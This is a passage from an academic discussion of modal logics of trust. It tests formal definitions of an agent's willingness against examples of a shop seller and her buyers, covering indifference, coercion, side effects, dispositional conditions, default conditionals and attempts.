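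The result also depends on how we describe keeping P. If we treat it as an action, such as shelving, the indifferent seller can't do it. If we treat it as not sending P, she keeps P by default, because not acting requires no preference. This is a flaw in the definition, because what an indifferent person does should not depend on what the modeller lists as an action.

Real sellers in this position just pick. If j tosses a coin and it comes up for sending P, she sends it, although she would have been just as happy to shelve it. To describe her, we have to read Pref_j as an operator for what she has settled on. She has settled on nothing until the toss, after which she has selected only worlds in which she sends P, and both axioms hold.

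The label Ch_j suits this reading better, and Lorini and colleagues read their goal operator the same way, as what an agent "has decided to pursue". But on this reading the definition no longer derives willingness from preference in the ordinary sense. The worlds that j dropped after the toss were as good in her eyes as those she kept, so we could not have predicted from a ranking of worlds by desirability which she would drop. A rule that selects the most desirable worlds would have kept both kinds. An agent's choice must therefore be an additional fact about her, beyond how she ranks worlds.

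Others may also find this fact hard to discover in advance. The equivalence implies that a capable seller has chosen to send P if and only if she is about to send it. This is not circular, because choice is a basic notion here and is not defined from action. But learning that willingness is choice helps i only if he has some other evidence of what j has chosen, such as her word.

### Willing to do either

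Now suppose that i and another buyer, k, have both ordered P. The seller has only one, and she tells them truthfully that she is willing to send it to either. Let α be sending it to i and β sending it to k. The obvious translation is

Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤ ∧ Pref_j Does_j:β ⊤

Since a normal operator is closed under conjunction, it follows that

Pref_j (Does_j:α ⊤ ∧ Does_j:β ⊤)

In every world she has selected, j sends P to both buyers. If no world allows this, the formula inside the brackets is false everywhere, so j has settled on a contradiction, which KD forbids. Therefore she cannot be willing to send P to either buyer.

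The problem arises even without closure under conjunction, so dropping closure by using a non-normal operator, one that doesn't obey all the principles of normal operators, wouldn't solve it. When P is on the shelf, j is capable of sending it to i and also capable of sending it to k. If she is willing to do each, then "can and prefers implies does" applies twice, and she does both.

A second translation says that she has settled on sending P to one of them:

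Pref_j (Does_j:α ⊤ ∨ Does_j:β ⊤)

This avoids the contradiction but does not express what she told the buyers. It follows from Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤, so it is also true of a seller who has settled on i and would never sell to k. *The Logic of Deliberate Action* raises a similar doubt about a birthday present. By classical logic, someone who has given a friend a book has given the friend a book or a record. But if he never thought of records, it is much less clear that he has *intentionally* given a book or a record.

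The second translation also doesn't imply that j sends P. Suppose j is able to send P to either buyer and has decided to send it to one of them, but hasn't decided which. Then Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤ and Pref_j Does_j:β ⊤ are both false, so by "does implies prefers" she sends P to neither.

Suppose we add a name for the action "α or β", which an agent does by doing α or doing β, and extend "can and prefers implies does" to it. Since j can do "α or β" and has settled on doing it, she does it. So she does α or she does β, and by "does implies prefers" she has settled on the one she does. This contradicts our assumption that she had settled on neither. So under the extended axiom, anyone who can do one of two things and has settled on now doing one of them must already have settled on which one.

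That describes j reasonably well at the moment she acts, because she has to write somebody's address on the parcel, but poorly a minute earlier, when her offer to both buyers was sincere. Her offer was about what she was open to doing, whereas the definition describes what an agent has decided to do.

### The weaker reading

We can express openness with the dual of Pref_j:

¬Pref_j ¬Does_j:α ⊤

This is true when j does α in at least one of the worlds she has selected. Roughly, she does not object to doing α. We can call this weak willingness and the original notion, Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤, strong willingness. Strong willingness implies weak willingness because, by KD, an agent who has settled on doing α has not also settled on not doing it.

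Weak willingness gives the right results for both of the last two cases. The indifferent seller is weakly willing to send P and weakly willing to shelve it. The seller with two buyers is weakly willing to send P to i and weakly willing to send it to k, because she sends it to i in some selected worlds and to k in others. It does not follow that she sends it to both in any single world.

However, weak willingness no longer lets us predict what the seller will do. If we replace strong willingness with weak willingness in "can and prefers implies does", every agent does whatever she can do and has not ruled out, so an indifferent seller both sends P and shelves it. Without such an axiom, we can't infer from her capability and weak willingness whether she will act. A buyer who hears "I wouldn't mind sending it" has reason to ask again, but he should not pay in advance on that basis.

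The condition for weak willingness is also very easy to meet. A seller who has never heard of i has probably not settled whether to send him anything, so she is weakly willing to send him P.

The two readings do different jobs, and it is possible to use one in each axiom. We keep "can and prefers implies does" as it stands and weaken the other axiom to

Does_j:α ⊤ → ¬Pref_j ¬Does_j:α ⊤

j does only what she has not ruled out. The indifferent seller can now send P or shelve it, and the logic doesn't specify which. A seller who has settled on sending P still sends it if she can, and one who has settled on not sending it still doesn't, so i can rely on a refusal as well as on a promise.

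Under the weakened axiom, an agent who acts need only be weakly willing, so the equivalence becomes a one-way implication and the short definition of trust no longer matches the long one. If i believes that j will absent-mindedly send him P, he believes that she will act but not that she intends to. He trusts her under the short definition, which seems wrong, so one would have to go back to the four conditions.

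### Foreseen side effects

Suppose j decides to send her only P to i, and she believes that k will then go without. Let α again be sending P to i, and let q be "k goes without P". Under realism, the reasoning that made the dentist's patient choose his pain applies to her too:

1. Bel_j (Does_j:α ⊤ → q), because she foresees the consequence.
2. Pref_j (Does_j:α ⊤ → q), by realism.
3. Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤, because she is willing to send P to i.
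4. Pref_j q, from lines 2 and 3, because Pref_j is a normal operator.

She has therefore settled on k going without. In their 2009 lectures, Herzig and Lorini list this pattern among the principles that a logic of intention should *not* contain: someone can intend one thing and believe that it implies another without intending the other.

The result is less clearly wrong for willingness. In ordinary English, j is willing to let k down, since she knew what would happen and went ahead. But she does not intend to let him down, because if k finds another P elsewhere, nothing she was trying to do has failed. The definition uses the same formula for willingness and intention, so under it j cannot be willing to let k down without also intending to.

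There are several ways to resist the inference. Weak realism blocks the second line, as it did for the patient. Cohen and Levesque instead rely on commitment over time, basing intention on persistent goals. According to the abstract of *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), their theory shows how agents can avoid intending all the foreseen side effects of what they intend. In Herzig and Lorini's simplest version, a persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent gives up only once she believes that she has achieved it or that it is impossible.

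To see how persistence helps, suppose that j's parcel to i comes back and that she now thinks k might have found a P elsewhere. She has to keep trying to get P to i, but she does not have to keep trying to deprive k. As soon as she doubts that k will go without, he has a P in some of her selected worlds, so she has dropped the supposed goal of depriving him without believing it achieved or impossible. Depriving k was therefore never a persistent goal, and she did not intend it.

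But this defence works only for intentions that last. Occurrent willingness concerns the next action. Herzig and Lorini define present-directed intention, like willingness here, as choosing that the action happen now. In both cases, there is no later time at which we could see j drop the side effect but keep the aim.

A more radical reply, like that of Su and others, is to give up closure. For example, a model could list the propositions j prefers instead of deriving them from a set of worlds. The list can then include "j sends P to i" without including "k goes without P". Another way to avoid the problem is to use degrees. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi represent beliefs and goals in possibility theory, which grades how possible things are. They report that their formalism avoids both the side-effect problem and the transference problem, in which believing that something is inevitable makes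 it a goal.

The equivalence between acting and being capable and willing still holds without closure for Pref_j, because its proof uses the two axioms and "do implies can" but not closure. One can therefore adopt a non-normal operator and still predict what j will do.

Two difficulties remain. The first arises when a side effect is itself an action. If the language contains the action "let k down", and j performs it by sending P to i, then it follows directly from "does implies prefers" that she prefers to let k down. Changing the operator doesn't help, because the inference doesn't use closure.

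The other difficulty is to retain the consequences that j does intend. To send P she has to pack it, and a seller who has decided to send it has normally decided to pack it too. In every world she has selected, she packs P and k goes without it. Packing is a means and k's loss is a side effect, but a set of worlds does not record this difference. A closed operator therefore counts both as intended, while an operator without closure can include packing and leave out k's loss only if the modeller specifies this by hand.

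### Coercion

An extortionist tells j that he will wreck her shop unless she sends him P. She believes him and decides to send it. She sends P in every world she has now selected, so she is willing under the definition. So is a seller who sends P because her customer has paid.

This is correct for prediction, since both parcels will go out, but it is less satisfactory for trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted a belief in the trustee's willingness to be about something internal to her, and we would hardly say that the extortionist trusts in j's good will. Intentional Agency Logic has the same limitation. When country B's threat makes country A decide against an embargo, the logic assigns A the goal of not imposing one, just as it would if B had offered A a generous trade agreement.

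An operator that depends only on whether j sends P in her selected worlds can't distinguish the threat from the payment, because she sends P in all of those worlds in both cases. An ordering with numbers can distinguish them by whether j ends up better or worse off than if she had been left alone with P. As before, keeping P is worth 1 to j, sending it for nothing is worth 0 and sending it for payment is worth 3. Payment raises the value of sending P from 0 to 3, so j sends it and ends up 2 better off. The extortionist leaves the value of sending P at 0 but lowers the value of keeping it to, say, −100. Sending P is again j's best option, but she ends up 1 worse off.

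This comparison requires a baseline, the situation j would have been in if nobody had approached her. People can disagree about what that situation is, and a logic of action can't determine it. For example, if i has already paid for P and threatens to sue unless j sends it, we have to decide whether to compare her position with keeping both P and the money or with having fulfilled the contract.

### A seller who is sure she will give in

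Suppose i comes to the shop without money and asks for P. The seller has not decided to give it to him, but she knows herself and is certain that she is about to. By realism, Pref_j Does_j:give ⊤ is true, so she is willing by the definition. P is on the shelf, so she is also capable, and by "can and prefers implies does" she hands it over. The logic therefore rules out the case where she is able to give P and certain that she will, but then refuses.

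One might hope to avoid this by replacing realism with weak realism. Nygren (2015), in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*, sets out two trust logics that have only weak realism, one of them the logic of the 2010 journal version. Both also contain the two axioms that link preference to action, and both assume introspection: an agent who has chosen something believes that she has chosen it, and an agent who has not believes that she has not. These assumptions are enough to bring the problem back:

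1. Suppose that j is sure she is about to act: Bel_j Does_j:α ⊤.
2. "Does implies prefers" is an axiom, so j believes it: Bel_j (Does_j:α ⊤ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤).
3. From these it follows that Bel_j Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤.
4. Now suppose that she has not in fact chosen to act. By introspection, Bel_j ¬Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤.
5. Lines 3 and 4 make her beliefs inconsistent, which KD45 rules out. So she has chosen to act: Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤.

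Agent j believes that people do only what they have chosen to do, so she infers from her coming surrender that she has chosen to surrender. In this logic, she cannot be wrong about her own choices.

Cohen and Levesque's notion of an achievement goal suggests another reply. To exclude trivial goals, Herzig and colleagues mention a condition that the agent does not already believe φ. If we add this condition to willingness, we get

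Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤ ∧ ¬Bel_j Does_j:α ⊤

Under the new condition, the seller who is sure that she will give in no longer counts as willing, but neither does any confident seller. Suppose j has settled on sending P and believes that she can. By introspection she believes that she has settled on it, and by "can and prefers implies does" she concludes that she is about to send it, which makes the new condition false of her. Only sellers who doubt their own capability could be willing. Cohen and Levesque's original version, in which the agent believes φ to be false, would be worse. For an action that is due now, it would require j to choose what she believes will not happen, which both forms of realism forbid.

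A better solution is to weaken "does implies prefers" so that j does only what she has not ruled out. Under weak realism, her belief that she is about to give in then implies only that she has not ruled out giving in. She is weakly but not strongly willing, and she can still refuse. This seems the right description of someone who expects to give in but has not yet done so.

Rao and Georgeff avoid the reduction by treating intention as a basic attitude with the same status as belief and desire. In their account, j can therefore be certain of giving in without intending to. But if willingness were defined in terms of intention in this sense, it would no longer be defined in terms of preference and action.

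Beliefs also cause trouble in the opposite case. Suppose j knows that her shelf is empty. She then believes that she is not about to send P, so under either form of realism she cannot have settled on sending it, and she is unwilling. The seller with the burst pipe counted as willing only because she had not yet seen the damage, and she stops counting as willing once she finds out. Yet she might truthfully tell i, "I'd gladly send you one if I had any." This describes what she would intend under other conditions, which a definition of willingness as a present choice cannot express.

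### Reluctance, habit and mistakes

The promise-keeping seller from Sen's discussion of commitment would rather sell P to k, but sends it to i. If Pref_j expressed what she would like best, she would be unwilling, and by "does implies prefers" she could not send it. She is willing and sends it if Pref_j instead expresses what she has settled on. Calling her willing is acceptable English, because a person can be both willing and reluctant.

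The definition doesn't capture how reluctant she is, because a yes-or-no operator can't express degrees. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that preferences generally form an ordering, but say they use the yes-or-no version for simplicity. This simplification does no harm while the terms of the sale are fixed, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to negotiate them.

Habits are harder to reconcile with the axioms. After twenty years, j slips a catalogue into every parcel without thinking about it. By "does implies prefers", she has chosen to do this, and by introspection she also believes that she has chosen it. We can defend saying that she has chosen it, since she once adopted the practice and could stop, but it is an exaggeration to say that she has a belief about it each time. A weaker axiom would only require that she has not ruled out adding a catalogue, which is true whether or not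 she is paying attention.

Plain mistakes are a worse problem. Suppose j accidentally drops her keys into the parcel and posts them to i. If "post the keys" is an action in the language, she has performed it, so by "does implies prefers" she wanted to. The weakened axiom also fails. The keys stayed in her pocket in every world she had selected, so she had ruled out posting them, and the axiom implies that she did not post them.

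Hübner and colleagues accept the consequence that "an agent's doing is by definition intentional", and Lorini and colleagues likewise restrict their logic to intentional actions. On this view, j's action is posting the parcel, not posting the keys. The loss of the keys is a result of her action, which we can express with After_j:post. Likewise, if somebody grabs j's hand and uses it to push the parcel into the postbox, the parcel is posted but j has not posted it.

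This is consistent, but it affects what the definition can explain. The aim was to build willingness from simpler notions, including action. If Does_j:α covers only what j does intentionally, we have to know whether she intended an event before we can decide whether it was her action. "Does implies prefers" is then true because of how we label the arrows, and no observation of a clumsy seller could count against it.

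Donald Davidson's theory of action suggests a less drastic repair. For Davidson, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. What j did was intentional as posting a parcel and unintentional as posting her keys. The names of actions in dynamic logic work like descriptions, and "does implies prefers" requires that an action be intentional under every name it has. We could require only one:

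If Does_j:β ⊤, then for some action γ, both Does_j:γ ⊤ and Pref_j Does_j:γ ⊤.

Whenever j does anything, she is doing something, γ, that she has settled on doing. When she posts her keys, γ is posting the parcel. She was capable of posting her keys and did so, but she was not willing to. The same axiom covers the seller who lets k down by sending P to i, provided that her operator isn't closed under consequence.

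The repair requires a logic in which an agent can perform several named actions at once. The logics Nygren describes allow this, provided all the actions performed at a moment lead to the same next state. Intentional Agency Logic allows only one named action at a time, so β and γ have to be the same and the new axiom reduces to the old one.

The table lists the results of the original definition, with both axioms in their original form and Pref_j as a normal operator, except where a row states a further assumption.

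| Case | Verdict | Possible repair | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice aims at the bullseye | Hits it | Name only basic actions, or add attempts | Success needs a separate account |
| Indifferent between sending and shelving | Willing to do neither, and does neither | Read Pref_j as a settled choice | Preference no longer determines willingness |
| Open to sending P to either of two buyers | Cannot be willing to do each without doing both | Use weak willingness | No prediction of what she does |
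| Foresees that k will go without P (realism) | Settled on k's going without | Weak realism or a non-normal operator | Inferences to intended means fail too |
| Sends P because of a threat | Willing, like a paid seller | Compare her position with a baseline | Needs numbers and an agreed baseline |
| Sure that she is about to give in (realism or introspection) | Willing, and gives in if she can | Weak realism, and an axiom that she does only what she has not ruled out | Acting no longer implies strong willingness |
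| Knows that her shelf is empty (either form of realism) | Unwilling | Define willingness by a condition | The condition has to be specified |
| Keeps a promise reluctantly | Willing, if Pref_j is a settled choice | Add degrees of preference | Gives up the yes-or-no operator |
| Adds a catalogue out of habit (introspection) | Willing, and believes she has chosen it | An axiom that she does only what she has not ruled out | Acting no longer implies strong willingness |
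| Posts her keys by mistake | Willing | Require one intended description for each action | Needs several named actions at once |

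## Defining willingness as a conditional intention

Suppose a seller, j, has P in stock but no orders. She has not settled on sending P to anybody, so she is not occurrently willing. But i, who may want a P in the spring, would be right to think of her as a willing seller. He would be wrong to think the same of a collector who has a P but would turn every buyer away. Neither has chosen to send P, but the seller would choose to if an order came.

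Herzig and colleagues describe this standing readiness with a conditional, as they did for lasting capability and lasting power:

Henceforth (κ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤)

The formula means that, from now on, whenever κ is true, j intends to do α there and then. An agent who satisfies it is dispositionally willing, and κ is the triggering condition. In the seller's case, κ might be that j believes that i has ordered P and paid for it, that he can prove it, and that she could face a penalty for not delivering. The formula concerns a type of action, which j can repeat, whereas occurrent willingness concerns a single performance due now.

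Herzig and colleagues call κ "the most delicate one to specify" of their three conditions. It stands for the circumstances in which the truster expects j to intend α, so two buyers may specify it differently. A regular customer may expect j to send P on credit, while a stranger may expect j to send it only after being paid. Both can be right, because j may have several sufficient reasons to send P, none of them necessary. She might expect a reward, follow a rule or wish i well.

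Small differences in κ can change whether an agent counts as willing. (The cases that follow are new derivations from the definition, except where they carry an author's name.) Suppose κ is just "j believes that i has ordered and paid for P", the order arrives at ten, and j takes her parcels to the post office at five. From ten o'clock κ is true, but Pref_j Does_j:send ⊤ concerns her next action, and at ten she is about to serve another customer, so by the formula she is unwilling. The next day κ is still true, since i did order and pay, so a willing seller would have to send him another P. To avoid both results, κ must include that it is time for the post and that j has not yet sent the parcel.

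The condition κ must also include j's belief that she has a P to send, since under either form of realism she cannot settle on sending one she knows she lacks. With this belief in κ, the seller who truthfully says "I'd gladly send you one if I had any" counts as willing. Herzig and colleagues note that j's own view of her capability matters here, since she may wrongly think she is incapable when i knows she is capable.

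### Requests and obligations

Lorini and Demolombe (2008), in *Trust and Norms in the Context of Computer Security*, distinguish trust in what a trustee does from trust in her disposition, which may be motivational or normative. Herzig and colleagues borrow a triggering condition of each kind from their work. An agent j is willing to do α *for i* if she intends α whenever she believes that i wants her to do it:

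Henceforth (Bel_j Pref_i Does_j:α ⊤ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤)

She is *obedient* if she intends α whenever she believes that she has an obligation to do it:

Henceforth (Bel_j Oblig Does_j:α ⊤ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤)

Here Oblig φ means that φ ought to be true. Herzig and colleagues suggest using the obligation operator of standard deontic logic, which obeys the system KD. Under this operator, Oblig φ is true when φ is true in all ideal worlds.

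An agent can be willing without being obedient, and vice versa. If a neighbour would like P as a present, a seller who is willing to send it for him will do so, but one who is only obedient might keep it, because she owes him nothing. If a court orders a seller to deliver P to a buyer who no longer wants it, an obedient seller will send it, but one who is only willing might not.

Both conditions depend on what j believes, even if her beliefs are false. If i wants P but j thinks he has cancelled his order, her willingness to send it for him has no effect. Herzig and colleagues conclude that, however trustworthy j is in general, i should not rely on her if he knows that she thinks he wants the opposite of what he does.

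The condition for willingness can also be met without a request, because realism implies that i prefers whatever he is certain of. Suppose i is late with a payment and is certain that j, a seller, is about to send him a reminder he does not want. Then Pref_i Does_j:remind ⊤ is true, and j believes it if she knows how certain he is. If she is willing to send reminders to those who want them, she must now send him one, because the formula counts his unwelcome expectation as a wish. Weak realism avoids this problem.

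The two dispositions conflict when a customer wants one thing and the law requires another. Suppose that i has paid for j's last P and wants it at once, but the authorities recalled the product an hour ago, and j believes that she must return her P to the manufacturer immediately. Let α be sending it to i and β returning it. If j is willing to do α for i and obedient with respect to β, then she intends α because she believes that i wants it, and β because she believes that she ought to do it. Her intentions contradict each other, like those of a seller who is strongly willing to send her only P to each of two buyers, so the logic has no model of her. Worse, her two dispositions imply that she will never hold both beliefs at once, although a kind and law-abiding seller can receive an order and a recall notice on the same day.

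Real sellers have priorities. If j puts duty first, we can add the condition ¬Bel_j Oblig Does_j:β ⊤ to the trigger for α, so that she is willing to send P to i unless she believes she must return it. But every other duty that could interfere needs its own exception, and nobody can list them all in advance.

### From dispositional to occurrent trust

The conditional form lets i form an opinion of j now and use it later. Dispositional trust, as Herzig and colleagues define it, has four parts. The first is that φ is a potential goal, meaning one that i does not rule out having one day (¬Bel_i Henceforth ¬Pref_i Eventually φ). The other three are i's beliefs in the lasting versions of capability, power and willingness, whose conditions are respectively E (the executability precondition of α), F (its effect precondition) and κ.

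The theorem is that if i trusts j dispositionally to do α in order to achieve φ, now has the goal φ, and believes E, F and κ, then i trusts j occurrently.

Herzig and colleagues state this without a proof, for any logic in which Bel_i and Henceforth are normal and Henceforth φ implies φ. The proof is short. For willingness it runs as follows:

1. Bel_i Henceforth (κ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤), from dispositional trust.
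2. Henceforth (κ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤) → (κ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤), because what is true from now on is true now.
3. i believes line 2, because it is a theorem and Bel_i is normal.
4. Bel_i (κ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤), from lines 1 and 3.
5. Bel_i κ, by assumption.
6. Bel_i Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤, from lines 4 and 5.

The same steps with E in place of κ show that i believes j is capable of α. With F in place of κ, they show that i believes j has the power to achieve φ by doing α. These two beliefs, the earlier result for κ, and i's goal are the four conditions of occurrent trust. The proof does not use the potential goal or the assumption that Henceforth is normal.

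i must believe that κ is true. If κ is the condition that j believes i wants P, then i must believe that she knows he wants it, not just want it. This is a good reason for sellers to confirm orders. His belief can still be false. If a machine sent the confirmation and j never saw the order, i trusts her in the full sense of the definition but doesn't get what he ordered.

The journal version, *A logic of trust and reputation*, keeps both kinds of trust but simplifies the dispositional kind. In Nygren's account, it replaces E, F and κ with a single condition k. The buyer believes that from now on, whenever k is true and he has the goal φ, j is capable of α, intends to do it and would achieve φ by doing it. Because this belief now covers only cases where he has the goal, the proof needs an extra introspection step, from his having the goal to his believing that he has it. One condition is easier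 to handle than three, but a buyer who learns that k is false can't tell whether capability, power or willingness is in doubt.

### Conditions that make everybody willing

If κ never becomes true, then κ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤ is true at every moment from now on, so j counts as dispositionally willing. For example, if κ is "somebody offers a million euros for P" and nobody will ever make the collector that offer, the definition makes him willing to send P if he receives it. That may be correct, but the definition also makes him willing to burn P on the same offer. He also satisfies Henceforth (κ → Pref_j ¬Does_j:send ⊤), so he counts as disposed both to accept the offer and to refuse it.

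The fault also affects ordinary offers, because Henceforth concerns only what will in fact happen. For example, two shopkeepers have the same character, and both would refuse to serve i. When i goes into one shop and is refused, its owner counts as unwilling. A fire closes the other shop before anyone orders, and for that reason alone its owner counts as willing to serve every customer who asks.

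A different choice of κ makes everybody willing even when κ does come true. Let κ be the intention itself:

Henceforth (Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤)

If κ is "j intends to do α", the conditional is a theorem, so everybody is willing to do everything on that condition. No one would propose this κ openly, but other conditions have the same effect. One is "j is about to do α", because of the principle "does implies prefers".

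Restricting κ to j's beliefs does not help either, at least in logics with introspection about choices, such as the one Nygren describes. Suppose κ is "j believes that she intends α". In such a logic j cannot be wrong about her own choices, so she intends α whenever κ is true, and the formula is again a theorem.

The claim that j is willing to send P *under some condition* therefore gives i no information, because it is true of the collector too. We also can't define κ as the weakest condition that makes the formula true, because that condition is the intention itself. We have to limit what κ may mention. For example, κ could mention requests, payments, obligations and j's beliefs about these, but not her present choices and actions or her beliefs about them. The claim that j is willing under some permitted condition is then substantive, provided that the condition can come true.

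Such a list also helps distinguish coerced willingness from uncoerced willingness. A seller who gives in to an extortionist has the same occurrent willingness as a seller whose customer has paid. Their dispositions differ, because the first sends P when she believes her shop is in danger and the second when she believes she has the money. A buyer who wants to rely on good will can leave threats off the list, although he still has to decide what counts as a threat.

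One could also treat willingness as a basic concept, without defining it. *Reasoning About Willingness in Networks of Agents* (Dehousse, Faulkner and colleagues, 2007) adds it this way to i*, a model of how agents depend on one another, to account for how vulnerable an agent is if the one it depends on fails it. There is then no need to specify κ, but a buyer would still want to know when the other agent will act.

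### One refusal in a hundred orders

Suppose j receives a hundred paid orders, fills ninety-nine and refuses one because the customer was rude to her. At the moment she refuses, κ is true but she lacks the intention. The formula is therefore false then and at every earlier moment, so j was not a willing seller even on the day of her first order. The formula is also false for a seller who takes the money and refuses all hundred orders.

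She is unwilling only if she lacks the intention to send P, so she is still willing if she intends to send it but finds her stock ruined. Oddly, a refusal ten years from now makes her unwilling today, while a refusal last year has no effect, because Henceforth does not cover the past.

We could add "and the customer is polite" to κ, so that j still counts as willing. But if we may add an exception after every refusal, no refusal will ever count against anybody's willingness. We would also need many exceptions, because if κ → Pref_j Does_j:send ⊤ is true, so is (κ ∧ λ) → Pref_j Does_j:send ⊤, for every λ. A seller who is willing to send P on payment is thus also willing to send it when she knows the payment is stolen money.

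The definition copes better with several reasons for acting. If j intends to send P whenever she has the money, and also whenever a friend asks, then she intends to send it whenever either is the case. But since neither reason is necessary, i cannot infer from its absence that she will refuse. If he has not paid, she may send P anyway out of friendship. To predict refusals, he needs a converse formula:

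Henceforth (Pref_j Does_j:send ⊤ → (κ₁ ∨ κ₂))

In words, j intends to send P only when κ₁ or κ₂ is true. This means the list of reasons is complete, which dispositional willingness does not require.

### Replacing the conditional

The mildest repair keeps the conditional and requires that κ be possible. Herzig and colleagues observe that dispositional trust, as they define it, does not guarantee that i thinks E, F and κ could all be true when he comes to have the goal. They offer a stronger first clause for cases where this matters:

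¬Bel_i Henceforth ¬(Pref_i Eventually φ ∧ E ∧ F ∧ κ)

This keeps i's trust from being vacuous. If he believed both that j would intend to send P on κ and that she would intend not to, he would have to believe that κ will never be true, which the clause excludes. But the clause concerns only what i thinks possible, so the collector himself still counts as both willing to sell for a million and willing to refuse.

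To repair willingness itself, we cannot simply add that κ will be true one day, because a seller who never gets an order would then be unwilling, and she was the reason for introducing κ. We could use the operators for historical necessity and possibility instead:

□Henceforth (κ → Pref_j Does_j:α ⊤) ∧ ◇Eventually κ

The formula requires that κ always comes with the intention on every history that is still possible, and that κ becomes true on at least one of them. The shopkeeper whose shop burns down now counts as unwilling, because on some histories without the fire she turns i away. But so does almost everybody else, because the formula is true only of sellers who could not refuse. If j is free to change her mind, then on some possible history, however unlikely, she receives a paid order and refuses it.

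A counterfactual avoids this. As in the conditional analysis of capability, we look only at the nearest world in which κ is true and check whether j intends α there. Remote worlds in which she has a change of heart no longer matter. In the nearest world where somebody offers the collector a million, he either accepts or doesn't, so he can't be disposed both to accept and not to accept. Adding to the condition can also now make the conditional false, because the nearest world with payment may differ from the nearest world with payment in stolen money.

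The rude customer is still a problem, just as the golfer's missed shot was for the conditional analysis. When j refuses, κ is true, so the counterfactual is false. If the definition puts Henceforth in front of the counterfactual, a single refusal again makes j unwilling. Dropping Henceforth leaves a claim only about her disposition today, which does not help a buyer who is planning for the spring.

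To allow for exceptions, we need a default conditional, one that holds normally or in the likeliest cases. Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, present a logic, SBTrust, built around such a conditional. The formula φ ⇝ ψ, read "φ supports ψ", means that ψ is true in the most likely scenarios in which φ is true. A model compares states in pairs by how likely they are, and the most likely φ-states are those that no other φ-state exceeds in likelihood. With B for belief, the logic then defines trust in ψ on the basis of φ:

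T_φ ψ = Bφ ∧ B(φ ⇝ ψ)

SBTrust defines trust but not willingness. Aldini and colleagues apply the word "willingness" to the truster, whose "decision trust" is his willingness to depend on something or somebody despite the risk. We can borrow their conditional to express willingness as κ ⇝ w, where w is the sentence "j intends to send P". We have to leave w unanalysed because their language allows no modal operators on either side of ⇝.

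The borrowed conditional fits the rude customer example because it does not obey modus ponens. Both κ and κ ⇝ w can be true while w is false, so one refusal need not make j unwilling. The conditional does not obey contraposition either. In an example from Aldini and colleagues, being a good vendor supports fast delivery, but slow delivery does not support the conclusion that the vendor is bad, because the delay may have other causes. Adding to the antecedent can also cancel the support, even when the antecedent already supported the addition. A customer who receives a defective item will most likely complain and most likely get a refund, but once he has the refund, he may no longer be likely to complain. Separate reasons can still be combined, as they should be. If payment and friendship each support w, then "payment or friendship" supports w.

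Vacuity is also less of a problem, because only a κ that is true in no state supports everything. If κ is true in some state, there is a most likely state among those where it is true, so κ cannot support both w and its negation.

The case changes, though, if we number the hundred orders and suppose κ includes that j will refuse exactly one, with nothing to indicate which. Then κ cannot support her filling each order unless κ is false. If it supported each of the hundred sentences, it would support their conjunction, that she fills them all, which contradicts κ. In SBTrust, anything that supports a contradiction is false. Aldini and colleagues use this reasoning to block the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will probably lose although one must win. For the seller, it means that ⇝ allows exceptions only if they belong to a less likely kind of case. Rudeness might mark out such a kind,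 but a random refusal does not.

Because of this tolerance, modus ponens is not available. The buyer i therefore cannot infer w from his beliefs in κ and κ ⇝ w, and the step from dispositional to occurrent trust fails. He would trust j in the sense of SBTrust without expecting her to intend anything. The logician Andrew J. I. Jones distinguishes two beliefs involved in trust, one in a regularity that may have exceptions and one that no exception will arise on this occasion. If i holds both, he can again conclude that j intends to send P.

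Aldini and colleagues also acknowledge a loss of deductive power. In one of their examples, a customer trusts a vendor based on the vendor's rating, its authentication by the marketplace, and the customer's occurrent trust as the Toulouse logicians define it. Occurrent trust enters as a single unanalysed sentence, so we cannot infer from it within SBTrust that the vendor is capable of anything or intends anything.

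Probabilities fit the numbered orders best. Each order can, without contradiction, have a 99 per cent chance of being filled. If the orders were independent, j would have about a 37 per cent chance of filling all hundred. Using probabilities requires a threshold for willingness, and κ must have a probability above zero.

| Form of the conditional | κ never comes true | κ is the intention itself | One refusal in a hundred |
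|---|---|---|---|
| Henceforth, as in 2008 | Willing | Willing | Unwilling |
| True on all possible histories, with κ possible | Depends on the other histories | Willing, if she might ever intend it | Unwilling |
| Counterfactual, with Henceforth | Depends on the nearest worlds where κ is true | Willing | Unwilling |
| Default, as in SBTrust | Depends on the most likely states where κ is true | Willing | Willing, if the refusal is a less likely kind of case |
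| Conditional probability | No verdict if κ has probability zero | Willing | Willing, if the threshold is 99 per cent or lower |

All of these conditionals hold trivially when κ is the intention itself. In the nearest world where j intends to send P, she intends to send it, and the probability that she intends to send it, given that she does, is 1. In SBTrust, φ ⇝ φ is an axiom. So whichever conditional we choose, we have to restrict what κ may mention.

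## Replacing preference by attempt

The axiom "can and prefers implies does" implies that a novice at darts who could hit the bullseye and has settled on hitting it must hit it. In reality, she first has to try, and she may miss. Similarly, the seller j with the burst pipe tries to get the product P from the shelf but fails. Some later definitions therefore describe a willing agent by what she tries to do, whether or not she succeeds.

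### The logic of intention and attempt

Lorini and Herzig (2008), in *A logic of intention and attempt*, made trying a basic notion. Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006) presented an earlier version of the logic in a talk, *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, using the example of raising an arm. If my arm is neither paralysed nor tied and I try to raise it, it goes up. If it is paralysed, my attempt changes nothing that anybody else could notice. If it is tied, it moves a few centimetres.

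We can write the new operator as Tries_j:α φ, meaning that j is about to try to do α and that φ will be true afterwards. Each action α also has an execution precondition, Pre(α), such as a free leg for kicking a ball. Does is now a defined operator:

Does_j:α φ = Tries_j:α φ ∧ Pre(α)

An action is an attempt whose precondition is true, and a failure is an attempt whose precondition is false (Tries_j:α ⊤ ∧ ¬Pre(α)).

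One axiom links the agent's mind to her conduct. With Ch_j for what j has settled on, it is

Ch_j Tries_j:α ⊤ ↔ Tries_j:α ⊤

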